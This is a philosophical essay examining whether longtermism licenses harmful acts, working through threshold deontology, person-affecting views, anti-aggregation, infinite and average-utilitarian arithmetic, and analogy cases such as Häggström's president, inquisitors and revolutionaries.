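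However, an argument can exclude killing from its scope without forbidding it. Greaves and MacAskill also don't say which constraints are serious. Their example suggests that lying can be permissible when a single life is at stake, so the clause may offer little protection against deception.

### A million lives, or ten million

Few philosophers think that side constraints hold whatever the consequences. The legal philosopher Michael Moore described himself in 1989 as a "threshold deontologist". As Alexander explains in *Deontology at the Threshold*, Moore thinks it wrong to kill or torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but permissible and perhaps obligatory if enough innocent people would otherwise die. Someone who accepts the constraint against killing without any threshold must let a million people die rather than kill one, which most people find harder to accept than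 a threshold.

Critics of longtermism can use this concession. Suppose the rule against killing gives way at one million lives. Killing a certain innocent person would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, and 10¹⁶ people will live in the future if humanity survives, which is Bostrom's figure for a population that never leaves Earth. The expected gain is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁷ lives,

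or ten times the threshold. Raising the threshold doesn't help much. If it were eight billion lives, roughly everyone now alive, a one in a million cut in the risk would still pass it. With Bostrom's 10³² lives for a civilisation spread through space, the original one in a billion would be worth 10²³ lives, more than ten trillion times the present population.

A forum essay, *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, calls Greaves and MacAskill's conditional "extremely modest", because moderate deontologists already allow high stakes to override even the most serious constraints. That is a good defence of the conditional, but it also helps the critics, because the more readily large numbers override constraints, the less reassuring it is that this particular argument avoids cases involving them.

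The verdict in the example holds only if the threshold counts expected lives and people who do not yet exist count in full. A threshold deontologist could reject either assumption.

| What the threshold counts | Amount in the example | Above one million? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives, including future people | 10,000,000 | Yes |
| Expected lives of people now alive | 8 | No |
| Lives that the killing will probably save | 0 | No |

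It is hard to say which row is right because it is unclear why constraints have thresholds at all. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Hurd describes Alexander's worry that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", and that deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples. If that is correct, a deontologist who adopts whichever row gives the most comfortable answer is making a second ad hoc change to the theory. Still, there are independent reasons to doubt the first row.

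### Expected deaths and likely deaths

The killing in the example almost certainly saves nobody, whereas in the cases that make thresholds attractive it saves people who would otherwise die. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, illustrates this difference with a philanthropist named Arthur, who can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund research on AI safety. The research would halve a one in a million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all hundred million people in a country.

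The research saves fifty lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment, but it cannot actually save fifty people. It has a 99.99995 percent chance of saving nobody, and otherwise it saves a hundred million. If Arthur chooses the research, he cannot tell the ten patients that fifty other people would have died if he had helped them, because he expects that nobody would have. If a hundred million people instead faced independent risks, he could expect to save about fifty of them, and Curran thinks his justification would be much better.

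Curran's case concerns whom to rescue, but the same point applies to killing. A person about to be killed for humanity's future could fairly ask whether her death will save anyone. We might therefore say that a constraint gives way only if breaking it will probably prevent the disaster. A high probability of disaster would not be enough, since extinction could be almost certain and the killing could still make practically no difference.

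This requirement blocks the example, but it has odd results near the cut-off. If "probably" means more than even odds, it forbids killing one person for a 49 percent chance of saving a billion people but permits it for a 51 percent chance of saving a million. It can also forbid a single killing but permit a billion of them. Suppose each killing gave an independent one in a billion chance of preventing extinction. A billion killings would then have about a 63 percent chance of success, and success would save 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million for each victim.

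The deontologist can avoid this by judging each killing separately. But suppose a thousand people each had to do something seriously wrong, and each wrong raised the chance of saving a city by a tenth of a percentage point. The rule would forbid them all to act, although together they would be certain to succeed.

The requirement also doesn't restrain someone who is convinced that disaster is close and that he can stop it, because he will think he has met the requirement. In that case, his confidence is more dangerous than the size of the future, since he could reach the same conclusion by counting only people alive today.

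### People who would never exist

On a person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing, so the 10¹⁶ future lives in the example don't count, which leaves eight lives in expectation. Moore's version of the threshold also gives some support to treating missing lives differently from deaths. According to Alexander, Moore thinks a constraint yields especially when breaking it averts something horrible, rather than merely making people well off. Preventing extinction both averts eight billion deaths and allows a very large number of people to have good lives.

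In her chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Charlotte Franziska Unruh argues against a duty to make the future go as well as possible. The forum essay *Longtermism* credits her with the point that causing harm is intuitively worse than failing to provide a benefit. But if killing someone is only a hundred or a thousand times worse than failing to provide a benefit of the same size, the benefits in a large enough future will still outweigh the killing. We can avoid this result only if failing to create someone counts for nothing against a killing, or for so little that no number of such failures could add up to one.

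Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people who have not been born. Any serious climate policy will also change who is born, since even a small act like helping someone across the road can do so. The people living in a hotter world would not have existed under a better policy, so it is hard to say that the worse policy made them worse off, a difficulty known as Parfit's non-identity problem. Greaves and MacAskill argue that if only effects on particular people could create duties, concern for the welfare of later generations would give governments no obligation to limit climate change. They think this conclusion is clearly wrong.

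That is a strong argument against ignoring every effect that changes who exists, but it does not show that we have a duty to ensure that future people exist. Someone could consistently believe that whoever lives in 2300 should have a habitable planet and that it would wrong nobody if no one were alive then. Mogensen argues that reflecting on the non-identity problem gives us plausible grounds to accept the longtermist claim about value but reject the claim about duty.

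Person-affecting views can still allow for astronomical stakes, because many people who see no duty to create happy lives also think it wrong to create miserable ones. On that view, preventing a future containing 10¹⁶ lives of torment would count in full, and the stakes would again pass the threshold for permitting the killing in the example.

Floris (2026) argues that distant future people already have some rights as "expected persons", but that these are less stringent than the rights of people alive now. He still thinks that respecting them should be a key moral priority of our time. This position is appealing to longtermists who don't want to treat present people as expendable. But if "less stringent" means that each right has some fixed fraction of the usual weight, a large enough population will make up for the discount. With a 90 percent discount, the ten million lives in the example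 would count as exactly one million. With Bostrom's larger figures, the discount would make no practical difference.

Counting only people alive today does not prevent such verdicts either. An act that cut the risk of everyone's death by one in 8,000 would save a million of them in expectation. If the act required killing someone, a rule that allows killing at a threshold of a million expected lives saved would permit it. Anyone who objects to that is objecting to the threshold, since the calculation doesn't rely on longtermism.

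### A billion small claims against a grave one

Many non-consequentialists think that no number of trivial benefits can outweigh a very serious harm. In the standard example, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him means interrupting a World Cup match for everyone watching. Most people think we should free him however large the audience is.

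Mogensen uses this case against the principle that high stakes override other moral considerations. He accepts that, with enough viewers, leaving Jones where he is would be impartially better. It is an improvement to relieve slightly milder pain in many more people, and repeating that step eventually leads to a vast audience who would lose only an uninterrupted match. If each step makes things better and "better than" is transitive, sparing that audience the interruption is better than saving Jones.

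It may seem that we could argue in the same way about what we ought to do. Mogensen denies this, because "ought to do this rather than that" need not be transitive. He takes an example from the philosophers Johann Frick and Frances Kamm:

- You ought to divert a runaway train from five people towards one person, whom it will kill, rather than let it kill the five.
- You ought to let it kill the five rather than push that person into its path, even though she would survive with terrible injuries and a life barely worth living.
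- But you should not divert the train and kill her rather than push her, since being pushed is better for her and worse for nobody.

So there can be an enormous amount of value at stake without any duty to choose the best option.

This can bear on extinction because a tiny chance of avoiding death may be a trivial benefit, even though death itself is not a trivial harm. Curran supports this with the case of Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a road with poor visibility. If he crosses, there is a very small risk that a car will kill him. Most people would say he must cross anyway, so he could not reasonably ask to be protected from that risk if that meant letting the child die. Curran concludes that no number of claims like Harry's can compete with the claim of someone facing near-certain death. In the killing example, each future person gets a one in a billion chance of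 benefiting, while the victim loses her life.

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, adds that a claim to be brought into existence seems weaker than a claim to be freed from extreme poverty, even without uncertainty. But he concedes that anti-aggregative views do not rule out killing one person to save thousands, because each of the thousands has as strong a claim to live as the victim. These views therefore block appeals to astronomical numbers of future lives only because the probabilities are tiny and because failing to create a life matters less than a death.

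Greaves and MacAskill think these views wrongly rule out some duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, sometimes has a duty to act even though acting would give each other person only a minute benefit. They acknowledge in a footnote that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people. Arthur's choice does, so the examples don't settle his case.

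The more serious problem is that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary disaster planning. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter in the Oxford volume, Curran imagines a volcano above a city of ten million people, with a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing them all. A government can either pay to remove the danger, which would save 5,000 lives in expectation, or treat one man, Donald, who will otherwise die. The view she is exploring requires the government to treat Donald, which she calls a hard bullet to bite.

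She suggests judging whole programmes instead of single projects. A country that protects enough cities from enough disasters can expect to save someone eventually. But a programme might have only a 70 percent chance of saving lives, and in that case her strictest version of the theory would still put Donald first. A useless project could also pass the test if it were part of a successful programme.

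Her other suggestion is to ask why the chance of success is low. An evacuation plan will work if the volcano erupts, and over a long enough period an eruption becomes likely. With the far future, she thinks, we can't tell whether our efforts will work at all, and waiting doesn't help. This is a real difference for vague attempts to steer civilisation over thousands of years, but it is less convincing for other projects longtermists support, such as a vaccine stockpile or a system that detects new pathogens, because these resemble the evacuation plan.

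Curran's argument is also weaker against large joint efforts. If crossing the road carried a one percent risk of death, many people would say Harry could stay where he was. A collective project that cut this century's extinction risk from 10 percent to 9 would spare every living person a risk of that size, so it could compete with the claims of patients like Arthur. The argument works best against a single donor whose contribution barely changes the risk.

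Defenders of these views also cannot always put saving an identified person first, because they would then have to let any number of unidentified people die to save that one. Heikkinen notes that Frick avoids this by treating the strongest individual claim as only one of several things that matter. But then a large enough expected gain can outweigh that claim. When Heikkinen compares a charity for the very poor with research on AI, he has to stipulate that the research is better in expectation but not overwhelmingly so, whereas longtermists hold that it is overwhelmingly better. Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do better to argue against limits on adding up claims than to accommodate them.

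### Where the ban on harmful means comes from

MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that good ends do not justify harmful means. He and Greaves defend a similar view in a footnote to their joint paper. The French Revolution may have had good long-term consequences by making the world more liberal and democratic, so they ask whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine, and they answer that it would not. They argue that when a constraint is this serious, it is much more plausible that the constraint is absolute or nearly absolute, or at least that breaking it requires more justification than a better expected outcome. They add that there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good without breaking the constraint; for example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

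The rule against harmful means does not follow from strong longtermism. Its claim about value implies nothing about rights, and its argument about duty sets serious constraints aside from the start. The rule must therefore come from the non-consequentialist part of morality, which Greaves and MacAskill leave in place.

Longtermists can take their priorities from one part of morality and their limits from another, so the rule need not be insincere or an afterthought. Similarly, a theory about which diseases to research first would not include the duty to obtain consent from research subjects, but nobody would say that it therefore permits experiments on unwilling people. Critics who say that longtermism as such permits atrocities overlook this distinction.

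But the critics can reasonably ask how firm the limit is. In their conclusion, Greaves and MacAskill say that any plausible non-consequentialist theory must give more consequentialist answers as the stakes rise. They also believe today's stakes are about as high as they can be. They can hold both beliefs and still forbid killing if the most serious constraints are exempt from this rule or weaken very little as the stakes rise. In the footnote, they endorse something close to that exemption, but they don't explain why a constraint should hold when 10²⁴ lives are at stake if far smaller stakes can override other moral considerations.

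The point about alternatives is a prediction about what choices people will have, and it is probably right most of the time. Violence and fraud are rarely the only way to achieve something, and they often fail. But the prediction does not protect a victim whose killer believes, rightly or wrongly, that he has no other options.

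## What changes when value is judged across the whole universe?

Rights and duties limit what people may do to bring about a better outcome. But deciding which outcome is better requires a standpoint, and the usual arguments for longtermism rely on the most detached one. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave the classic description of this standpoint.

### Sidgwick's impartial standpoint

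Sidgwick (1907) argues in *The Methods of Ethics* that a prudent person gives next year's happiness the same weight as today's, except to the extent that it is less certain. He thinks we form the idea of universal good in a similar way, by combining the goods of different individuals instead of different moments. One person's good is then no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless we can expect to produce more good in one case than in the other. He also finds it self-evident that a rational being should aim at good in general. He concludes that we should care about anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know or achieve.

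Sidgwick's phrase "the point of view of the universe" describes how a person reasons when she gives herself no special weight. He doesn't mean that the universe has opinions, and his apologetic "if I may say so" suggests that he was a little embarrassed by the phrase.

This impartiality brings him close to longtermism. He counts the happiness of every sentient being, and he says that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. For him, posterity matters as much as the present, except that we are less sure how our acts will affect later people and whether they will exist. He also argues for the total view, that the population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. He admits that this has "a certain air of absurdity", because nobody can measure happiness so exactly.

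In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener rejects strong longtermism but agrees that time doesn't matter in itself. Suppose the whole universe will freeze at midnight and restart a thousand years later, without anyone noticing. You would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for tomorrow's birthday, although it is now a thousand years away. Discounting future goods by even 0.01 percent a year would make our interests count more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people living in a million years.

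Sidgwick's standpoint gives some support to the licence objection. He says "I ought to speak the truth" and "I ought to keep my promises" are not self-evident to him and need further justification. For a utilitarian, that justification is the happiness these rules produce, so breaking them could be right if it produced more.

Sidgwick expected most people to lead fairly conventional lives. He thought that the test of a right act need not be the motive for it, and that people often produce more happiness when they act from motives other than universal benevolence. They know their own needs best, work harder for themselves, and can usually do most good for the people close to them. These reasons depend on what does the most good in practice, so someone who became convinced that she could do far more good for people in the distant future would lose most of these reasons for putting her neighbours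 first.

### Can anyone reason from there?

Bernard Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, objects that Sidgwick's standpoint separates the theory that justifies a person's dispositions from the dispositions that make her who she is. For example, a woman may be loyal to an old friend. Seen from Sidgwick's standpoint, her loyalty is a useful device for producing happiness, but she acts for her friend's sake. If she came to see her loyalty as a device, she would no longer be loyal in the same way. Williams also doubts that anyone could step outside all her commitments at once and assess them, since her reasons for preferring one thing to another come from those commitments.

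The objection also has a political side. If most people produce more happiness when they don't think like utilitarians, a small elite might keep the theory to itself and manage everyone else. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer used Sidgwick's phrase as the title of a 2014 book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* lists them among the many utilitarians who have drawn on him. They think reason lets us recognise that a stranger's good matters as much as our own, even though evolution has given us much stronger feelings for our families. If so, we can reach the standpoint without first giving up our attachments. A mother on a school admissions board can see that her daughter has no better claim to a place than any other child without loving her daughter any less.

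That is a good answer to the claim that nobody can take up the standpoint, but it doesn't show that the standpoint should always decide what we do. Sidgwick concedes that no argument can prove an egoist wrong if he says only that his own happiness is the ultimate end for him. Argument can reach the egoist only if he claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because then he must say the same of everyone else's. A person with commitments could likewise accept that an outcome is impartially better and deny that this settles what she should do.

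### A massacre and a misstep

Critics who think the cosmic standpoint makes people callous often quote a line from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The passage distinguishes extinction from disasters that leave survivors, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic that kills 95 percent of humanity. Bostrom writes that, from the perspective of humanity as a whole, a collapse of civilisation with survivors is a setback from which we might recover, "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

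The line plays on Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon, and a joke about billions of deaths is in poor taste. But in the next sentence Bostrom writes that, for our moral and prudential attitudes, "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". In an endnote, he returns to Parfit's question of how much worse extinction would be than the death of 99 percent of people, and says the answer depends on one's theory of value. So he is sorting disasters by whether humanity could recover, without settling how bad each would be. This context doesn't entirely clear him, because in the endnote he also refers readers to *Astronomical Waste*, which argues for putting safety first.

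The perspective of "humanity as a whole" also differs from Sidgwick's standpoint, because Sidgwick adds up the good of individuals. If a pandemic killed 95 percent of eight billion people, he would count 7.6 billion deaths, each as important as any other, and would subtract nothing for the survival of the species. The disaster is a "misstep" only when we compare it with the whole of human history, past and future. That comparison shows what share of all human life was lost, but the deaths are just as bad however long that history is.

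### Does anything matter on this scale?

Some people look at the size of the universe and conclude that nothing we do matters. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to protect the future or to avoid harming people in the present.

In *The Absurd* (1971), Thomas Nagel rejected the usual arguments that nothing we do matters. If nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that happens in a million years matters now, including the fact that our acts won't matter then. Our small size doesn't show that our acts don't matter either, because a life that is absurd would be just as absurd if we filled the universe. Nagel also pointed out that many reasons need no further support. It is reasonable to take aspirin for a headache, or to stop a child from touching a hot stove, whether or not the universe has a purpose.

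He still thinks life is absurd, because we can't help taking our concerns seriously but can always step back and see them as arbitrary. He recommends meeting this with irony rather than despair. His point about size also counts against the hope that settling the galaxy would give human life a meaning it now lacks.

Guy Kahane's *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2014) distinguishes value from significance, which something has if its value stands out against the other value around it. Empty space and lifeless rock have no value, so no amount of them can make us insignificant. If Earth has the only intelligent life, it may contain most of the value in the universe, and what happens here is enormously significant. If there are billions of other civilisations, we are much less significant, but torturing someone is just as bad as it would be if we were alone.

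Kahane's distinction between how significant something is and how bad it is also explains why Bostrom's word "misstep" is misleading. His line is about a massacre's significance in human history, but critics read it as a judgement of how bad the massacre would be. A longtermist who concluded that the massacre would be less bad because it had little significance would be making the same mistake as the nihilist.

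### When the total is infinite

Shares of the total stop making sense if the universe is infinite, a possibility that many cosmologists take seriously. In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), Bostrom asks what follows for people who judge acts by the total value of the world. Suppose there are infinitely many inhabited planets with happy people on them. If we create another 10¹⁶ happy lives, the total does not increase:

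∞ + 10¹⁶ = ∞.

If the universe contains infinitely many happy people, adding one more doesn't increase their number. Suppose they are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can give the new person number 1 and move everyone else up by one, using the same numbers as before. If there are also infinitely many miserable people, we can't calculate the overall balance, because subtracting one infinity from another gives no definite answer.

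On this way of counting, a murder and a rescue leave the world equally good. Any atrocity would then be permissible, in line with the licence objection. But longtermists would also have no argument, because human extinction would not lower the total either.

A natural repair is to compare outcomes by the differences between them. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) describes one such proposal, from Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne. We compare two possible worlds person by person, count a person's welfare as zero in a world where they don't exist, and add up the differences. If a murder deprives the victim of 40 units of welfare and affects nobody else, it makes the world worse by 40, however many people live elsewhere.

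Adding up the differences an act makes works as long as it affects finitely many people. If its effects spread through an endless future, helping some people and harming others, the differences might run 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 and so on. These come to 0 if we group them in pairs from the start, but to 1 if we leave out the first 1, pair the rest, and then add it back. Bostrom also considers counting only what the agent can affect, but a tiny chance of affecting infinitely many people would then dominate every decision. Tarsney and Thomas call the general problem unresolved. Still, if the arithmetic can't show that a murder makes things worse, we have much more reason to doubt the arithmetic than to doubt that murder does so.

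### What happens to averages in a large universe

In a finite universe, average utilitarianism seems to avoid astronomical stakes. It ranks outcomes by how well off people are on average, so a vast future population doesn't count for much just because it is vast. If ten billion people each have a welfare of 1, raising them all to 2 is better, on this view, than adding any number of new people at 1.5.

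Tarsney and Thomas show that this changes once we include everyone whom our choice does not affect. Suppose that *N* individuals will exist whatever we do, with average welfare *a*, and that we can add *n* people at welfare *w*. The new average is

(*Na* + *nw*)/(*N* + *n*),

and subtracting the old average *a* gives the improvement:

*n*(*w* − *a*)/(*N* + *n*).

If *N* is much larger than *n*, this is very nearly *n*(*w* − *a*)/*N*. Since *N* is the same for every option, we can ignore it when ranking them and compare *n*(*w* − *a*), to which each new person contributes *w* − *a*. Adding twice as many people therefore does twice as much good, as on the total view, except that a life improves the world only if its welfare is above *a*.

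The table compares adding one person at welfare 10 with adding a hundred people at welfare 1, when everyone else has an average welfare of zero.

| Others who exist either way | Average after adding one person at 10 | Average after adding a hundred people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

If nobody else exists, one very happy person is better than a hundred moderately happy people. The hundred are better once there are more than ten other people. As the number of others grows, the hundred become close to ten times as good, which matches the ratio of the two groups' total happiness.

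The real number of others is probably enormous because animals can fare well or badly too. Tarsney and Thomas suppose that a hundred billion mammals have been alive at any time in the past 66 million years, and that a tenth of them die and are replaced each year. That makes

10¹¹ × 0.1 × 6.6 × 10⁷ = 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals.

Even if we count each animal for less because of its smaller brain and shorter life, the mammals amount, by one estimate, to about 2.3 × 10¹³ human lives, thousands of times the present human population.

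Tarsney and Thomas then compare preventing extinction, which adds 10¹⁷ future people at welfare 2, with raising ten billion present people from welfare 1 to 1.5. If nobody else has ever existed, an average utilitarian finds preventing extinction about twice as valuable. If there are 10¹³ others whose welfare averages zero, it is about 4,000 times as valuable, and with 10²⁰ others, about 40 million times. So critics cannot avoid astronomical stakes just by switching from totals to averages. They may still be able to avoid acting on tiny probabilities, because Tarsney and Thomas compare outcomes and leave open how an average utilitarian should treat risk. The result also doesn't cover person-affecting views.

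Average utilitarianism does not always support longtermism when value is judged across the whole universe. If civilisations elsewhere are much happier than ours will ever be, a long human future would lower the average, and preventing extinction would make the universe worse. If most other beings are small animals with short, unpleasant lives, the average may be below zero. Adding enough miserable people would then be better than adding a few happy ones, provided the miserable people suffered less than the average animal. An average utilitarian would therefore need to know how well off even prehistoric animals were before judging whether humanity should continue.

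She might decide to average only over those her acts can still affect. But this can lead two people with the same values to work against each other. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, A acts before B and must create either someone with welfare 0, who will die before B acts, or someone with welfare −1, who will live afterwards. B can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6. If A creates the person at 0, B ignores him and creates the one person at 6, since an average of 6 is better than 5. If A creates the person at −1, B creates the three people at 5, which makes the average 3.5 instead of 2.5. A counts everyone, so for her the first outcome averages 3 and the second 3.5. She therefore creates the person at −1 to influence B's choice, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

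### A life spent on the far future

Even if longtermists are right about the value of the future, a person may doubt that she could live by their priorities. Riedener develops this doubt in a way similar to Williams. He accepts the longtermist's numbers and probabilities and denies only that we should care as much about people in the distant future as about our contemporaries.

One of Riedener's reasons concerns authenticity. He describes Leah, a Zen teacher who finds meditation tedious and doesn't really believe the philosophy she teaches. Her life seems false because she has built it around something she doesn't value. Riedener assumes that a good life contains various goods, such as friendship and achievement, and that life in a million years will be radically different from ours. Perhaps our descendants will sense magnetic fields and enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets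 around them. We can't appreciate such goods, and we don't even know which ones there will be. Someone who devotes her life to promoting them is therefore in a worse position than Leah, who at least knows what Zen is.

Riedener's other reason concerns meaning. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, with great care. Egan claims that Imani's happy life gives his life as much meaning as it gives Djamila's. Riedener thinks he is wrong, even if Egan could have predicted how well Imani would turn out. Her virtues and friendships express Djamila's character and efforts, but hardly express anything about Egan. Our relation to people living in a million years is like Egan's to Imani, because countless other causes will shape their lives.

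Riedener then imagines Kaya, an Eritrean politician devoted to improving her country's schools, who tries to follow longtermist priorities in everything, including her job, her votes, and whether to tell minor lies or betray someone's trust. She considers benefits to people around her only to break ties. He thinks morality cannot demand such a life, and that it is not the life she has most reason to lead.

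Longtermists can answer that a large enough future population makes up for any fixed discount, as it does with Floris's less stringent rights. Riedener replies that concern for our contemporaries must sometimes take priority, however large the future population is. He admits it is hard to say when, and accepts that we should spend much more on the far future than we do.

He also considers the objection that many people find protecting humanity's future deeply meaningful. He suggests they may care about the flourishing of the species, which doesn't become more important with every additional trillion people. That may be true of some, but others have more familiar motives. A scientist might develop a vaccine against an engineered plague to protect her children and neighbours, whose lives she understands, and the same vaccine would help protect everyone who might come later. As Sidgwick saw,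 she can promote the general good without thinking about it.

This doesn't help when the interests of present and future people conflict. The better reply in those cases is that Riedener's reasons belong to individuals. Authenticity and meaning are features of a person's life, and a government has no such life, yet his main example is the United States deciding between aid to Ukraine and research on AI safety. An official choosing where to bury radioactive waste shouldn't put it where it will leak into the water of people living ten thousand years from now, even though she may have no idea what they will enjoy and may get no sense of purpose from protecting them.

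## What do the analogy cases show?

Some ways of protecting the future harm nobody, such as burying radioactive waste more carefully. Critics of longtermism prefer examples in which protecting the future requires killing people now, and they often add that inquisitors and revolutionaries have reasoned this way before. Longtermists use examples in which ignoring the danger would be a terrible mistake. These cases differ in several ways at once, so our reaction to one of them may have little to do with the size of the future.

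### A president and a one-in-a-million threat

The most useful case is in Olle Häggström's book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). He imagines the head of the CIA telling the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity. The evidence is credible, and the lunatic has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, but nobody knows who he is or exactly where. Häggström fears that a president who took Bostrom's arithmetic seriously might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

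About 83 million people live there. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the expected loss from the lunatic's project is

8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 8,000 lives,

so the attack is about ten thousand times worse than the threat. If we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives,

or ten billion, and the attack is about 120 times better than doing nothing. The two sides are equal when the future contains

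83,000,000 / 10⁻⁶ = 8.3 × 10¹³ lives,

which is 83 trillion.

Humanity could reach 83 trillion births without settling other galaxies. At roughly 130 million births a year, that would take about 640,000 years. Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* says that humanity would have hundreds of thousands of years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. A president who gave Bostrom's figure only a one percent chance of being right, and otherwise expected no future at all, would still attack, because the expected loss would be 100 million lives. He would hold back if he shared Thorstad's pessimism. With eight billion people in each century and a constant 20 percent risk of extinction per century, the expected loss from the lunatic's project would be only 40,000 lives.

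Häggström offered the case as a warning against using Bostrom's conclusion as a literal guide to policy, not as a rejection of concern for the far future. In a review of the book, the philosopher Bergström (2016) finds him torn. Häggström seems to think that we should spend nearly everything we can on preventing extinction, but he also resists that conclusion, which could demand too much of people alive today. He has since complained that Torres's citation misleadingly suggests he opposes longtermism. Balwit sees the passage as a healthy sign that longtermists can criticise themselves. That may be so, but Häggström's support for longtermism doesn't resolve his worry that the theory lacks limiting conditions.

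### Would the attack make extinction more likely?

Longtermists can reply, very plausibly, that a nuclear attack on Germany would raise the risk of human extinction by far more than one in a million. Germany has nuclear-armed allies, smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests around the world, and every government would learn that another might annihilate its people because of a rumour. If the attack raised the risk of extinction by even one in ten thousand, the expected loss would be 10¹² future lives, compared with 10¹⁰ saved. Balwit makes the more general point that longtermists have no reason to recommend an act that would damage the long-term future.

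This reply reaches the right answer for a strange reason. The 83 million deaths are less than one percent of the ten billion lives on the other side of the comparison, so the reply condemns the attack almost entirely because of the added danger to people not yet born. The reply also fails if we change the weapon. Suppose the president has a poison that would kill everyone in Germany, could not spread, and would look like a natural disaster. The added risk of extinction might then be below one in a million, and the president's original argument would again justify the killing. Few people would find the poisoning more acceptable than the bombing. To condemn both regardless of side effects, a longtermist needs a side constraint like the one Greaves and MacAskill accept, or a reason not to let tiny probabilities decide the matter.

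Haydn Belfield points out in *Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"* that critics have long made this objection to every form of consequentialism. A smaller version of the case shows he is right. Suppose the CIA had traced the lunatic to a village of 5,000 people. The threat amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, so a strict consequentialist would destroy the village even without considering later generations. Häggström's president has to count future generations to justify the attack only because it would kill a whole country.

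Belfield adds that other ethical views may also require destroying Germany "if it would prevent extinction", but that is easier to justify than an attack with only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it. Many threshold deontologists would accept the destruction of one country if everyone on Earth, including its inhabitants, would otherwise certainly die. Far fewer of them would accept an attack that would almost certainly save nobody.

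The one-in-a-million probability is also doubtful. No intelligence service could reliably tell a threat that likely from one a thousand times less likely, and at one in a billion the expected loss would be ten million lives, well below 83 million. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to decisions that depend on a single chain of best guesses. Drawing on the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky, it recommends weighing several independent perspectives and asking how well things usually go when people act on such estimates.

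If someone in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world, then someone in most other large countries, including the president's own, probably does too. If the president followed the same policy everywhere, he would bring about the extinction he was trying to prevent. This is a better longtermist reply than the one about retaliation and smoke, because it works whichever weapon he uses. But it holds only if the German threat is not unusual, and the president's mistake, on this reply, is still a miscalculation.

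### Heretics and sacrificed generations

Medieval Christians had a more extreme version of the president's sum. Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that obstinate heretics deserve death. Rulers executed people for counterfeiting money, which supports only earthly life, and he thought it much worse to corrupt the faith, which gives life to the soul. If a heretic might lead even one listener to hell for ever, the possible loss is infinite, and no earthly punishment seems too severe if it stops him.

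The best critics of persecution could accept that eternity matters more than a lifetime. Montaigne, writing about witch trials in the 1580s, remarked that to roast a man alive for our conjectures is to set a very high price on them. John Locke argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that force cannot produce sincere belief, and that only sincere belief saves anyone. He also noted that every church considers itself orthodox, so rulers with the power to enforce the true religion will often enforce a false one. Montaigne's remark also applies to the president, who would be killing 83 million people for a conjecture.

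The inquisitor and the president are very different in other ways. The inquisitor is almost certain the danger is real, whereas the president thinks it almost certainly isn't. The souls at risk also belong to people who already exist, so someone with a person-affecting view could make the inquisitor's argument without caring whether humanity has any future. The same is true of anti-abortion violence, another common comparison, because the killers believe their victims are ending lives that have already begun.

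Revolutionaries are closer to longtermists because they did ask living people to suffer for later ones. Alexander Herzen was a Russian exile who had seen the revolutions of 1848 fail. He asked whether his fellow radicals really wanted to condemn the living to be caryatids, the carved women who hold up a building, so that others could one day dance on the floor above. He thought an infinitely distant goal was a trap, and that a goal had to be nearer, even if it was only the labourer's wage or pleasure in the work.

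*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* opens by quoting two later versions of this argument, both from the twentieth century. In Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon* (1940), the old revolutionary Rubashov is in prison, waiting for his own party to kill him. He remembers writing that he and his comrades had thrown out every convention except logic and were "sailing without ethical ballast". In the lecture "Utopia and Violence", Karl Popper states the rule that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations".

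Popper argued that anyone who sets out to build an ideal society must first decide what it will be like. People disagree about ideals, and he thought no scientific method could settle the disagreement. Utopian planners must therefore win over their rivals or crush them, and because the work takes generations, they must keep suppressing anyone who proposes a different goal. He recommended fighting concrete evils such as poverty and disease instead, since people can recognise these without agreeing on an ideal.

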